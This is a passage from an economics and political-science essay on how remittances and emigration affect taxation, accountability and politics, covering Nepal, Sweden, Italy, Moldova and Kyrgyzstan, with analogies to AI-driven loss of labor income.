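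Scholten comes closest to separating remittances from migration in a survey, by including both in the same calculation. The migration measure covers anyone who has lived abroad or has a family member who has, including family members still away. Each column below shows the difference in odds associated with one of the two, after allowing for the other.

| Activity | Depends on remittances | Migration in the household |
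|---|---|---|
| Discussing politics | +22% | +19% |
| Joining others to request government action | +25% | +34% |
| Demonstrating | +43% | +37% |
| Contacting a local councilor | +27% | +37% |
| Contacting a member of parliament | +36% | +47% |

Migration and remittances both matter, by similar amounts. If a study left migration out, some of its effect would probably be attributed to remittances. Even this comparison is imperfect, because it depends partly on families who have a migrant but receive no remittances, and they may differ in other ways. Their migrant may have failed to find work, or they may be rich enough not to need help. The migration measure also mixes people whose relatives are away now with people who have come back, and it does not capture what migrants tell their families by phone.

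Duquette-Rury and Chen reached a different conclusion about voting by following about 2,000 Mexican municipalities from 1990 to 2013 and measuring emigration, return and remittances separately. As more people left, turnout in local elections rose among those who stayed, and it fell as more people returned. Money sent to families had no detectable effect, though turnout rose where emigrants' hometown associations did more to pay for public works. These results cast doubt on the older Mexican findings but do not overturn them, because Goodman and Hiskey studied a presidential election and people may care about a mayor for different reasons.

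One of Maydom's interviews separates the effect of money from the effect of a relative's absence more clearly than anything else in this research. Jamahl, a Tunisian, had been active in a trade union while his brother, a journalist in Italy, supported the family. The brother lost his newspaper job and began to send less. He was still abroad, but Jamahl now had to earn more himself and gave up the union. Researchers could look for thousands of such cases with a survey that questioned the same families every few years and recorded how much they received. Most of the surveys used so far question different people each time and ask only whether money arrives or how much a person depends on it.

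These studies also compare recipients with their neighbors, which would hide any change that affects both. Goodman and Hiskey found low turnout among residents of high-emigration towns, some of whom may have had no relative abroad. In a country like Tonga, where remittances support much of the economy, a shopkeeper with no migrant in the family still lives on the money his customers receive. If he and his customers lost interest in politics to the same degree, comparing them would show no effect.

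## How governments raise revenue when citizens earn abroad

Nepal can't tax a wage earned in Qatar, so it taxes what the worker's family buys with the money, and shopkeepers help to collect the tax. In the fiscal year that ended in mid-July 2026, Nepalis abroad sent home Rs 2,363 billion, almost twice the Rs 1,241 billion that the government raised from all sources, according to the central bank's review of the year (Nepal Rastra Bank, *Current Macroeconomic and Financial Situation of Nepal*, 2026).

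Few governments tax remittances as they arrive. Families rarely report the money as income, and tax offices can't trace cash sent in envelopes. Only five of the 40 developing and formerly communist countries in a 2005 World Bank survey taxed remittances, according to *Remittances and Public Finances* (Asatryan, Bittschi and Doerrenberg, 2016). Colombia and Peru used a tax on financial transactions, Poland and Georgia used the income tax, and Ecuador used its value-added tax.

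### From a remittance to a tax receipt

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses collect in stages. Each business charges VAT on what it sells, subtracts the VAT it paid on what it bought, and hands the difference to the government. An importer pays VAT at the border, on top of any customs duty.

Suppose a family in Nepal receives Rs 50,000, or about $325, from a son in Qatar. The family spends Rs 25,000 on rent, school fees and food from neighbors, all untaxed in this example. It repays Rs 9,745 of a loan and spends the remaining Rs 15,255 on an imported phone that was worth Rs 10,000 at the border. The example assumes a customs duty of 15% and uses Nepal's standard VAT rate of 13%.

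| Stage | Calculation | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duty at the border | 15% of Rs 10,000 | Rs 1,500 |
| VAT at the border | 13% of Rs 11,500 | Rs 1,495 |
| VAT at the shop, which charges Rs 13,500 before tax | 13% of Rs 13,500, minus the Rs 1,495 already paid | Rs 260 |
| Total | | Rs 3,255 |

The government collects 6.5% of the remittance, 92% of it at the border. If the shopkeeper sells the phone off the books, the government loses only Rs 260. This makes imports attractive to tax where officials cannot check every shop's accounts.

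The neighbors, the landlord and the school also spend what they receive. If they and everyone after them divide their money as the family did, half of it goes to other local people each time, and the total tax is:

3,255 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 3,255 × 2 = Rs 6,510

That is 13% of the original remittance. The true figure depends heavily on what people buy. Diesel costs Rs 120.71 a liter at Nepal's border, and the government adds Rs 41.76 in tax, or about 35%, according to ShareSansar's *Fueling the Treasury*. Electric vehicles worth Rs 25.56 billion brought in Rs 15.47 billion in tax, or about 61%, according to Himal Press' *EV imports down 20% in 2025/26* (2026).

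A local wage of the same size would not necessarily bring in more tax. Until recently, a Nepali earning Rs 50,000 a month at home (Rs 600,000 a year) owed income tax at the ordinary rates only on the part above Rs 500,000. The budget for 2026/27 raises this threshold to Rs 1 million, according to Nepal Rastra Bank's *Macroeconomic Report* (2026), so the whole wage now falls below it. In a poor country, most workers earn too little to pay much income tax wherever they work. The treasury therefore loses less when citizens earn abroad than Germany or the United States would lose if AI replaced wages that their governments tax heavily.

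### A treasury that depends on imports

Nepal's government has come to rely more on indirect taxes, which people pay through prices, as remittances have grown. Direct taxes, mainly on personal and company income, now supply about a quarter of its revenue.

| Share of Nepal's government revenue | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect taxes | 61.1% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| Direct taxes | 26.2% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
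| Non-tax revenue | 10.6% | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Other receipts | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

In the first two months of 2025/26, VAT supplied 33% of revenue, customs duties 22%, income tax 21% and excise, a tax on particular goods such as fuel and alcohol, 18%, according to Chaudhary (2025) in *Government Revenue Composition Shifts*. Over the first eleven months, all taxes on imports combined made up 46% of tax revenue. If that share held for the full year, the government collected about Rs 25 for every Rs 100 of imported goods.

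Nepal's government revenue thus depends more directly on imports than on remittances, and the two can move in opposite directions. In 2022/23 the government restricted imports because it was running short of foreign currency. Remittances rose that year from 20.2% to 23.1% of GDP, according to the IMF's 2025 review, but goods imports fell by 22% and tax revenue dropped from Rs 984 billion to Rs 866 billion. Economic growth also slowed, so the restrictions may not explain the whole drop.

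In 2025/26, remittances to Nepal rose by 37%, or Rs 640 billion, while government revenue rose by only Rs 62 billion. Even if remittances caused all of the revenue growth, the government received less than Rs 10 of each extra Rs 100. This was partly because families did not spend all the money. Imports grew by 16%, and bank deposits grew by more than Rs 1,000 billion. A weaker rupee also raised the rupee value of each dollar sent home, and Nepal Rastra Bank thinks more migrants were switching to formal channels, which raises only the recorded total.

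Nepal's government still depends on its citizens, but more for their spending than for their work. If a young man gives up a low-paid job in Kathmandu for a better one in Qatar, the treasury may collect more tax because his family buys more imported goods. It would gain less if a local factory began to make those goods, because it would lose the customs duty and have to collect VAT from the factory instead of at the border. This weakens one financial reason for the government to create jobs at home, as expected from the argument about citizens' lost economic importance.

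### How much tax remittances bring in elsewhere

Ebeke (2010), in *Remittances, Value Added Tax and Tax Revenue in Developing Countries*, compared up to 98 developing countries, with and without VAT, from 1980 to 2006. Remittances raised tax revenue only where a country had VAT. In those countries, extra remittances worth 3.5% of GDP raised tax revenue by 0.3% of GDP, or about 8 cents per dollar. Remittances also made revenue steadier there, because families with money from abroad can keep buying through a recession. Ebeke (2014) reached the same conclusions in a later version of the study.

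A government may adopt VAT because it wants more revenue, which would distort a comparison between countries with and without the tax. Ebeke therefore used the share of neighboring countries that already had VAT as an instrumental variable, since governments tend to copy their neighbors.

The 8 cents is only the effect in the first year. Ebeke's equation lets revenue adjust slowly, with about 64% of any change carrying over into the next year. If remittances rose and stayed higher, the eventual effect implied by his figures would be

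0.083 ÷ (1 − 0.638) ≈ 0.23

or 23 cents per dollar. Ebeke doesn't report this long-run figure, and it is sensitive to small errors in the carryover.

Like Ahmed, Asatryan and his co-authors used oil prices to separate cause from correlation. About 47% of the world's outgoing remittances in 2013 came from the 20 largest oil producers. The researchers' instrument combines the previous year's oil price with a country's distance from its three nearest oil producers. In their working paper, an extra 10% of GDP in remittances raised VAT and sales tax revenue by about 3% of GDP but had no statistically significant effect on income tax revenue.

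| Source of estimate | Extra tax per 100 remitted |
|---|---|
| Worked example, family's own spending | 6.5 |
| Worked example, including later spending by others | 13 |
| Nepal, 2025/26 | Less than 10 |
| Ebeke, first year | 8 |
| Ebeke, long run | 23 |
| Asatryan and colleagues, VAT and sales taxes only | 34 |

The last figure is hard to believe. At Nepal's VAT rate, a family that spent an entire remittance on taxed goods would pay 11.5% of it in VAT, so local people would have to spend the same money about three times to produce 34%. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3% to 64% that includes all the other figures in the table. Informal transfers may also inflate it, since families pay tax when they spend money that the remittance statistics miss.

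Another problem with the oil-price method is that it allows for lasting differences between countries and a steady trend over time, but not for shocks that hit every country in the same year. Expensive oil can raise sales-tax revenue even if remittances don't change, because a percentage tax on fuel brings in more when fuel costs more. Asatryan and colleagues reply that this should affect countries near and far from oil producers equally. That would answer the objection if they compared countries only within the same year, but they also compare years of high and low oil prices.

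In this study, the estimated effect of remittances on total tax revenue was about as large as the effect on VAT, but so uncertain that it could also be zero. That uncertainty doesn't mean remittances leave total revenue unchanged. The evidence shows that governments can tax remittances when people spend them, but it is too weak to show how much revenue they get.

Governments also change their tax systems when remittances rise. They become more likely to introduce VAT, but those that already have it lower the rate by about 6 percentage points for an extra 10% of GDP in remittances. The working paper found that they raise income-tax rates as well, but the journal version (Asatryan, Bittschi and Dörrenberg, 2017) does not include that result. The lower VAT rates suggest that some governments give part of the extra revenue back to shoppers, which a greedy state would not be expected to do.

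### What the tax bargain requires

Taxes on spending bring in some of the revenue that Abdih and colleagues' model leaves out, but they don't necessarily preserve the tax bargain.

The bargain can work in two ways. A government that needs people's cooperation to collect a tax may offer them something in return, since they could otherwise hide their income or refuse to pay. People may also watch a government more closely because they think it is spending their money, but this requires them to notice the tax, whether or not they could withhold it.

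Import taxes do badly on both counts. The family in the example sees a price of Rs 15,255 for the phone. The receipt may list the VAT, but not the Rs 1,500 in customs duty. If the family objects to how the government spends the money, it can go without a phone or buy a smuggled one, but it has no tax bill to refuse.

Importers know exactly how much tax they pay and can bargain over it with officials who need the revenue. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, describes how North African governments use trade restrictions to favor well-connected businesses, which support the regime in return. Control of the border can therefore give a ruler patronage to distribute even when remittances go straight to families. Malik still considers the political effects of remittances more ambiguous than those of oil or aid, because so many people receive them.

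### Experiments on taxpayers' demands

Countries with visible taxes differ from other countries in many ways, so researchers have turned to experiments. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports one conducted with a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It covered 356 neighborhoods of a large city where most people had never paid a formal tax. The government sent property-tax collectors to a random subset of these neighborhoods.

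In the neighborhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% in the rest. Weigel measured whether residents attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points (31%) higher in the taxed neighborhoods, which implies roughly 21% compared with 16% in the rest. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

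This is strong evidence that a tax campaign can make people demand more from a government, but it isn't clear that paying the tax caused this, since only about one owner in nine paid. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods also came to see the government as more capable, perhaps because officials had finally visited their homes, which they don't do to collect VAT.

Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) comes closer to testing whether people have to notice a tax before it affects their political behavior. Her experiment involved 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Indonesia. Some took part in an information campaign that stressed the taxes citizens pay, and others in one about windfall revenue. Those in the tax campaign were more likely to monitor the government and take political action against the politicians in office. The campaign did not raise anyone's taxes, so awareness alone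 made a difference, at least for a while.

Lucy Martin used a game in Uganda to study how taxation affects citizens' willingness to punish leaders. One player acted as a citizen and another as a leader, who decided how much of a common fund to share and kept the rest. The fund came from a tax on the citizen's earnings in one version and from outside in the other. Citizens could give up some of their own money to punish the leader, and they were more willing to do so when they had been taxed. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain the same amount.

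The result has not held up everywhere. Martin, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson later ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda for *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*. They found that people were about as willing to act over the misuse of aid or oil money as over the misuse of taxes. People may regard all public money as theirs, whether or not they paid it in.

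In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite? How Hiding Taxes Erases Accountability Demands from Citizens*, the same four researchers also studied taxes that people pay through prices. They found that citizens' demand for accountability depended on seeing the tax. If they are right, remittance-dependent governments collect much of their revenue in the way least likely to lead citizens to demand accountability.

These experiments measure what citizens demand, which a government can ignore even when town halls are full. They also last months at most, while historical accounts of the tax bargain describe struggles over generations. They make it plausible that visible taxes encourage people to speak up, but they don't show that governments improve as a result.

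### Hidden taxes and a few large taxpayers

Hidden consumption taxes probably preserve only part of the accountability that visible taxes encourage. The government still benefits when families have money to spend, but families have less reason to ask where their taxes go and no easy way to withhold them. People can also demand accountability when taxes are hidden, however. Nepal relied mostly on indirect taxes when young people rose up in September 2025, in a movement that Nepal Rastra Bank connects with demands for better government and good jobs. The government elected the following March cut income tax, the most visible tax, lowering the top rate from 39% to 29% and raising the threshold.

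A remittance-dependent country could instead make more of its taxes visible. Families spend part of their remittances on houses, which a local government can tax even if it can't trace the wages that paid for them. These taxes may be less unpopular than one might expect, since recipients in Latin America were relatively willing to pay municipal taxes.

A government that taxed a few AI firms would be more like a customs office that collects from a handful of very large importers. Most citizens would never get a tax bill, and the firms would do the bargaining. They could threaten to move or to invest less, while a family that refuses to buy a phone has no comparable leverage. In Nepal, an importer's tax bill depends on what families can afford, but an AI firm might earn most of its profit from other firms or from customers abroad. The government would then no longer have a financial interest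 even in what its citizens spend.

The experiments in Ghana and Uganda give some reason to think people would still object if officials stole this money, and Paler's results suggest telling them about it could matter. A government could also keep a small, visible tax on households to encourage participation. Weigel's campaign shows that this tax might not have to raise much. But if AI firms already supplied the revenue, the government would lose almost nothing when citizens refused to pay the small tax.

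## What emigration does to politics at home

Citizens, like AI firms, can threaten to leave a country. When many citizens do leave, politics at home changes even if they never send money back. They take their votes, skills and grievances with them, and the people who stay may become harder to replace.

In 1970 Hirschman expected that exit (leaving) would weaken voice (pressing for change from within). Emigrants are often the young, skilled and discontented people who might have run for office. But workers who could leave have less to fear from an employer or an official, and those who stay become scarcer and so more valuable. By 1978 Hirschman thought that exit could also strengthen voice, having considered how democracy spread in Europe after mass emigration to America.

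### Losing the people who push for change

A government can reduce opposition at home by letting its critics emigrate before they organize. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Cuba, which arguably strengthened its regime by allowing a mass departure by boat from the port of Mariel in 1980. Some writers have said the same of emigration to the United States from Mexico and Haiti. These claims are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if the emigrants had stayed.

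Italy is a better test, because its towns lost people at very different rates after the 2008 financial crisis. *Does emigration delay political change?* (Anelli and Peri, 2017) uses an instrumental variable that combines each town's older emigrant networks with economic conditions abroad. For example, a town whose earlier emigrants had gone to Germany would lose more people when Germany had jobs.

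In Italian towns that lost more people to emigration, the share of local elected officials who were young, female or college-educated grew more slowly. Political participation was lower, and parties opposed to the status quo won a smaller share of the vote. These towns were also more likely to have their council dismissed, which can happen when a council cannot pass a budget, so emigration seems to have affected how well they were governed too.

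Part of this may simply reflect who has left. A town with fewer young graduates has fewer of them to elect, even if everyone who stays is as politically active as before. Recorded turnout can also fall, as in Mexico, if emigrants remain on the electoral roll. Giesing, Schikora and Shima, in *Emigration and Elections*, note that emigrants vote less in their home country even when they have the right to, and that their missing votes can decide a close election. A government trying to stay in office, though, benefits about equally whether its opponents have become discouraged or moved abroad.

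Governments also influence how easily emigrants in different countries can vote. *Elections in Moldova* reports that Moldova reduced the number of polling stations in Russia after 2020, and calls the decision discriminatory. Many Moldovans live in Russia, but too few have voted there to decide a national result, except possibly in the 2024 constitutional referendum.

Other researchers expect emigration to create resentment among those left behind, which would make them more rebellious instead of less. *Emigration as an Electoral Issue* objects that such studies often infer resentment from local emigration rates without checking whether residents feel it. The Italian results partly avoid this problem because they describe elections and councils, but they can't show why the remaining residents voted as they did.

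### Swedish emigration and the labor movement

Between 1860 and 1920, 1.3 million people, about a quarter of Sweden's average population, left the country, mostly for the United States. During the same period, Swedish workers built a powerful union movement and the Social Democratic Party. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) examines whether emigration helped them do so.

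Karadja and Prawitz's instrument for emigration combines frost with proximity to a port. Frosts in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 ruined harvests and started the first wave of emigration. Leaving was cheaper for people who lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95% of emigrants, so the same frost drove out more people there. Because frost can also affect politics by making a place poorer, and living near a port can affect it through trade, they controlled for each separately and used only the extra emigration from places that had both.

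A shock in the 1860s could affect emigration for decades because early emigrants helped others follow. Up to half of all Swedish emigrants traveled on tickets prepaid by people they knew in America.

| Outcome in Swedish municipalities | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | Doubling | +2.3 percentage points |
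| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | +0.32 percentage points |
| Turnout in national elections, 1911–1921 | 10% | +0.8 percentage points |
| Vote share of left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10% | +1.2 percentage points |
| Welfare spending per person, 1919 | Doubling | +40% of the average |
| Voluntary switch to an elected local council by 1919 | Doubling | +4.7 percentage points |

These effects are large. The increase in membership would move an average municipality into the top tenth, and the left's average vote share was only 24%.

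Karadja and Prawitz think the chance to leave strengthened workers' bargaining position. Swedish employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members. A worker with a cousin in Chicago could more easily risk joining a union, since he had somewhere to go if he lost his job and house. Unions encouraged emigration, and there is some evidence that wages for unskilled workers rose where more people left.

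The welfare figures for 1918 support this explanation. Until the following year, local voting rules gave rich residents up to 40 votes each, so most poor people had little formal say over the budget. Welfare spending was still higher where emigration had been higher. Local elites may have spent more on welfare to keep workers from leaving, although Karadja and Prawitz can't rule out other reasons. They also cite Robert Margo's research on the American South, where the possibility that Black residents would leave limited how much local governments could discriminate against them in school spending.

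Other explanations fit less well. If the emigrants had all been people who would never have joined a union, their departure would have raised the membership rate without changing anyone's behavior, but the estimated effect was too large for that to explain all of it. As far as Karadja and Prawitz could tell, Swedes did not simply copy American ideas either. Free churches and temperance lodges had strong American influences but did not gain members where emigration was higher. Money from America is harder to dismiss, because it is not one of the study's four main explanations, and the prepaid tickets show that emigrants did pay for things at home.

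The result is disputed. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the study, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) finds no relationship between emigration and these political outcomes after correcting what he sees as errors in the emigration data and in the treatment of frost. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) had answered an earlier version of the comment in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom*. They reported two tests in which the data errors did not bias their results, and argued that his additional controls removed most of the variation the method needs, so a real effect would be hard to detect.

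That is a reasonable defense, but a finding that depends on one instrument and disappears under stricter controls deserves only moderate confidence. The mechanism is easier to believe than the exact numbers. Duquette-Rury and Chen provide some independent support for it, finding that turnout in Mexican local elections rose among those who stayed behind.

The findings from Italy and Sweden need not contradict each other. Swedish emigrants were largely poor rural people whose work landowners and factories wanted, and the emigration lasted two generations. Italy's emigrants left during a slump, when employers had few jobs to offer. Workers gain little bargaining power by threatening to leave if their employer was about to lay them off.

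### What migrants pass on

Emigrants can also influence politics through what they tell people at home. Moldova is a useful case because its emigrants went both to Russia and to the more democratic countries of Western Europe. By 2008, about 500,000 people had left the country of 3.6 million. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues (2016) compared communities whose emigrants had gone to different places and concluded that emigration contributed to the fall of Europe's last Communist government.

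For each additional percentage point of emigration to a full democracy, the Communist vote in Moldova in 2009 was 1.3 percentage points lower, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2017). The loss of emigrants' own votes could not alone produce so large a drop. In a town of 100 voters where 50 support the Communists, the departure of one supporter would reduce the party's share to 49 out of 99, a fall of about half a percentage point. The rest of the drop has to come from people who stayed and voted differently. Migrants' influence grew as phone calls to Moldova increased sharply from 2005, and migrants in Russia reinforced support for the Communists.

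The contrast between destinations makes remittances a less likely explanation for the result, since migrants in both places sent money home. Remittances could still explain it, however, because wages were higher in Western Europe and migrants there may have sent more.

Catia Batista and Pedro Vicente tested something closer to accountability in Cape Verde, an island country off West Africa. *Emigration and democracy* (Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues, 2014) reports that they surveyed people about corruption in public services and gave them a stamped postcard to mail if they wanted the national media to publish the results. More people mailed the card in places with more migrants, and the effect was stronger for migrants who had come back. Only migration to the United States had this effect. Portugal is also a democracy, but migration there made no difference, so living under an elected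 government may not be enough to change what migrants expect of their own.

In a 2016 study, Docquier and his co-authors looked for an overall effect in about 100 developing countries. They used distance, shared languages and past guest-worker programs to predict each country's emigration. A country whose emigration rate was 10 percentage points higher scored about 0.16 higher for political rights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel estimates suggest that an effect of this size takes 20 to 25 years to develop.

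The estimate combines all the effects of emigration, including those of remittances. It also covers only emigrants to 20 members of the OECD, nearly all of them established democracies, so it may not apply to a country that sends most of its workers to Russia or the Gulf. *The effect of emigration on home-country political institutions*, a review from IZA World of Labor, also finds that the benefits come from emigration to countries with developed institutions. Countries near rich democracies may become more democratic for other reasons, such as trade or diplomatic pressure. When Docquier and colleagues allowed for differences between world regions, the estimate for political rights fell to about 0.10, and the effect on another standard democracy index was no longer statistically significant.

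Emigration can make people want less from the state. *How Migrating Overseas Shapes Political Preferences* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth, 2025) reports a field experiment in India that helped a randomly chosen group find work in the Middle East. Because selection was random, the results should not reflect earlier differences between migrants and other people. Those who got help emigrated at high rates, and their support for taxation and redistribution fell significantly. They had also become more confident about money and more convinced that people should rely on themselves.

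The emigrants' families did not turn against redistribution, though they had become better off too. They grew more dependent on remittances. At least in this setting, this counts against Doyle's view that money from abroad leads recipients to want less social insurance. It also suggests that earning an income changes political attitudes in a way that receiving one does not. People living on AI income would be in the same position as the families, since they would not have earned the money themselves.

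### When graduates leave

Emigration by skilled workers causes losses that emigration by farm laborers does not. If a government trains a nurse and she moves to London, the government loses what it spent on her training and the clinic loses her work. Remittances do not solve this quickly, because a family that can pay for private care still needs somebody to provide it, and a new nurse takes years to train. A ministry that loses its accountants and engineers has more trouble collecting taxes or supervising a road project. Educated people also tend to take a greater part in public debate, so their departure may weaken it.

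The Italian town councils are the most direct evidence here that emigration damages administration. Anelli, Basso and colleagues (2019) found in *Youth Drain, Entrepreneurship and Innovation* that larger emigration from an Italian local labor market also reduced the number of new firms there between 2008 and 2015, including firms owned by young people. More new firms could have employed some of those who stayed, giving them an income that did not depend on politicians.

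Losing graduates does not always ruin a country's institutions. By one estimate, 67% of Cape Verde's graduates live abroad, or 60% excluding those who left before they were 18 and got their degrees elsewhere. Yet the country's institutions score well by African standards.

The chance to work abroad may encourage people to study. If 20 people train as nurses in the hope of emigrating and only ten leave, the country may end up with more nurses than if nobody could leave. Graduates who return can also bring back skills and expectations. Antonio Spilimbergo found that people who had studied abroad promoted democracy at home if they had studied in democratic countries, although his data could not separate those who returned from those who stayed abroad.

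In an earlier version of their paper, Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues (2011) tried to weigh the gains from emigration against the losses. They found that both emigration and a more educated population improve institutions. Unskilled emigration should therefore help, but skilled emigration could help or hurt, because it also leaves the remaining population less educated. Their 2014 estimates show that the gains and losses can be nearly equal. If five graduates emigrated from a country of 100 adults, ten of them graduates, the graduate share of the remaining adults would fall from 10% to about 5%.

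| Long-run effect on the political rights score (0 to 1) | Basic estimate | Allowing for differences between regions |
|---|---|---|
| More emigration | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Fewer graduates at home | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Whether the total is positive or negative depends on which estimate is used. If the hope of emigrating led enough people to study that graduates recovered to 7% of adults, the total would be positive in both columns. In the 2011 simulations, which allowed for this effect on education, skilled emigration generally had a positive effect, though it was significant in only a few countries in the short run and in many in the long run.

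The losses from emigration tend to come before any gains, because the gains depend on schools and universities being able to expand and on prospective students believing that foreign employers will want them. Evidence from Italian municipalities shows that damage can appear within a few years. The evidence for gains comes more from simulations across countries than from direct observation of public services.

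### Scarce workers and unneeded workers

Emigration and AI that replaces labor can both leave a household living on income that does not come from local work, but they have opposite effects on its bargaining power. When Swedish laborers emigrated, employers had fewer workers to bring in the harvest, so those who stayed could bargain for more. AI that replaces labor weakens workers' bargaining power because employers can do without them.

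A standard bargaining formula makes the difference clearer. Let o be what a worker could earn elsewhere, and v the most his employer would pay to keep him. If they split the gain from working together equally, his pay is

o + ½(v − o)

The figures below are made up.

| Situation | o | v | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has only poor alternatives nearby | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| He could emigrate to a better job | 60 | 100 | 80 |
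| He could emigrate, and many of his coworkers already have | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| AI can do his job for 50, but foreign employers still want him | 60 | 50 | No deal; he emigrates |
| AI can do his job for 50, and foreign employers use it too | 20 | 50 | 35 |

The ability to emigrate raises a worker's pay from 70 to 80 because his employer would lose something if he left. In the fourth row he can still leave, and is right to, but his employer would lose nothing if he did and so has no reason to offer him anything to stay.

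Swedish elites in 1918 may have accepted higher welfare spending because they needed laborers. A government funded by AI income, however, would lose little revenue when people emigrated and would have fewer people to support, so it might encourage its critics to leave. Cuba's departures from Mariel may be a better guide to how it would behave than Sweden's unions, though an elected government would still have to answer to the voters who stayed.

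Scarce labor can itself lead to automation, which complicates the contrast. Swedish farmers replaced labor with capital where more people emigrated, and *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) examines the old idea that expensive labor encourages labor-saving inventions. But Swedish workers who lost one kind of job could find another in which employers needed them. The share working in industry rose along with emigration, and factories were good places to organize a union. The concern about AI is that it could do the new jobs too. In that case, pushing up wages through emigration would only give employers another reason to replace workers.

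### Whether skilled people would leave countries that own no AI

If AI income went mainly to a few countries, people elsewhere would have strong reasons to move there. In the first years, employers in those countries might still compete for engineers, doctors and managers who could work well with AI. Skilled people would probably leave first, as they often do now, and help relatives follow. The countries they left would lose officials and taxpayers just when they had to decide how to tax or regulate foreign AI firms.

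This might not last. Rich countries admit many skilled migrants because their employers need them, and that need would shrink if AI could do their work. A country that paid its residents a share of its AI income would attract even more migrants, but it would also have a new financial reason to keep them out, since each arrival would mean another payment. With less chance of emigrating, fewer students in Manila or Praia might train as nurses or engineers, and their countries would lose the extra graduates who now stay behind.

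Nursing and other jobs in which people prefer a human could be an exception for a long time, and no one knows how governments would set immigration policy in such an economy. But if the richest countries did close their borders, governments elsewhere would have to deal with educated, discontented people who could not leave. The Italian evidence suggests that emigration weakens the opposition, so keeping these people at home could strengthen it, but they could no longer win concessions by threatening to emigrate.

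## What happens when the money stops

A household that lives on remittances can lose them in several ways. A recession in Russia may cost a Kyrgyz builder his job, the Russian government may expel him, or he may decide to stop sending money. His family is short of money in each case, but the politics differ. A recession gives nobody bargaining power, because nobody can offer to end it. But a government can demand concessions in return for letting migrants stay, as can migrants in return for sending money.

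### Blaming the president for a foreign recession

*When the Money Stops* (Tertytchnaya, De Vries and colleagues, 2018) examines how people in formerly communist countries judge their own leaders when remittances fall. Its main evidence is a survey of the same 3,000 households in Kyrgyzstan, repeated every year from 2010 to 2013. The study includes only people who received remittances, which avoids comparing families that have a migrant with families that don't.

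In a typical year, about 15% of these recipients got both less money and fewer payments than the year before. Their trust in the president, on a scale from 1 to 4, then fell by 0.49 points relative to other recipients. A landslide lowered trust by 0.38 points, and a farm loss lowered it by 0.56. The study's online appendix, *Supporting Information for “When the Money Stops”*, gives results from other methods.

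| Method | Effect of a fall in remittances on trust in the president |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, allowing for lasting differences between households | −0.49 |
| Multilevel model, grouping people by household and year | −0.23 |
| Comparing similar people | −0.21 |
| Comparing similar people with similar farm losses and landslides | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |

Every method shows a drop in trust, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The amount of money seems to matter less than the interruption. Each extra 100,000 soms a year, about $2,100, raised trust by only 0.045 points. At that rate, losing the average yearly remittance of about 77,000 soms would reduce a family's trust by 0.03 points, though a few very large transfers may distort this estimate.

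Two wider surveys show the same pattern, but more weakly. In a 2006 survey of 26 countries, people who received remittances rated their trust in the president 0.07 points higher than other people did on a five-point scale. A 2010 survey in 28 countries asked who was responsible for the global financial crisis. People whose remittances had fallen were 2.7 percentage points more likely than similar people to name their own government, but they did not rate its overall performance significantly lower.

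Tertytchnaya and her co-authors' attempt to separate cause from correlation is less convincing. Their instrumental variable combines changes in Russian unemployment with the share of women in each household. They reason that women in Kyrgyzstan have more trouble finding work and so need more help. The variable predicted remittances well, but when Russian unemployment rose, households with many women received more money. The researchers had not been sure whether to expect an increase or a decrease, and suggest that migrants who lost formal jobs found informal ones.

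The Kyrgyz figures above reflect a 2020 correction by Tertytchnaya and colleagues, who had matched some people wrongly from one year to the next. The correction changed little, except that one of their three measures of remittances no longer had a significant effect. According to FORRT's *When the Money Stops*, an entry in an atlas of replications, one outside team reproduced the original study's main coefficient and another reproduced three of the five results it checked.

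Tertytchnaya and her co-authors found little sign that presidents lost support for making it harder to send money or for failing to help when it stopped, which would be reasonable grounds for punishing them. Trust in local community leaders also fell, although a village leader has no influence over transfers from Moscow. Recipients' satisfaction with public services did not change. The researchers conclude that people wrongly hold their leaders responsible for events abroad. The fall in trust in local leaders also fits a simpler explanation, that people who lose income trust everyone less.

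If people do blame their leaders, accountability fails even though voters pay attention and react. Suppose a good government raises household incomes by 2% a year and a bad one lowers them by 2%, while remittances are equally likely to add or subtract 10%. Incomes then rise by 12% or fall by 8% under the good government, and rise by 8% or fall by 12% under the bad one. Voters who dismiss a government whenever incomes fall will dismiss both kinds half the time, so governing well doesn't improve a politician's chances of staying in office. If remittances moved incomes by only 1%, the same voters would keep every good government and remove every bad one.

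In a summary of their article, Tertytchnaya and colleagues accept that such voting may be rational where the party system is weak. They call the result a form of "political dependency" because economic events abroad shape politics at home. The result also complicates the evidence from Latin America that recipients forgive their government for a weak economy. They may forgive it only while the money keeps coming, and may judge their president partly by the economy of the country where their relatives work.

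### The Bangladeshi boycott of 2024

In July 2024, Bangladeshis abroad tried to cut off remittances to their home country. Students in Bangladesh had been protesting against a quota system that reserved more than half of government jobs for particular groups. Police and members of the ruling party's student wing attacked them, and the protests grew into an uprising against Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for more than 15 years. Calls to stop sending remittances spread through Facebook groups, hashtags and YouTube.

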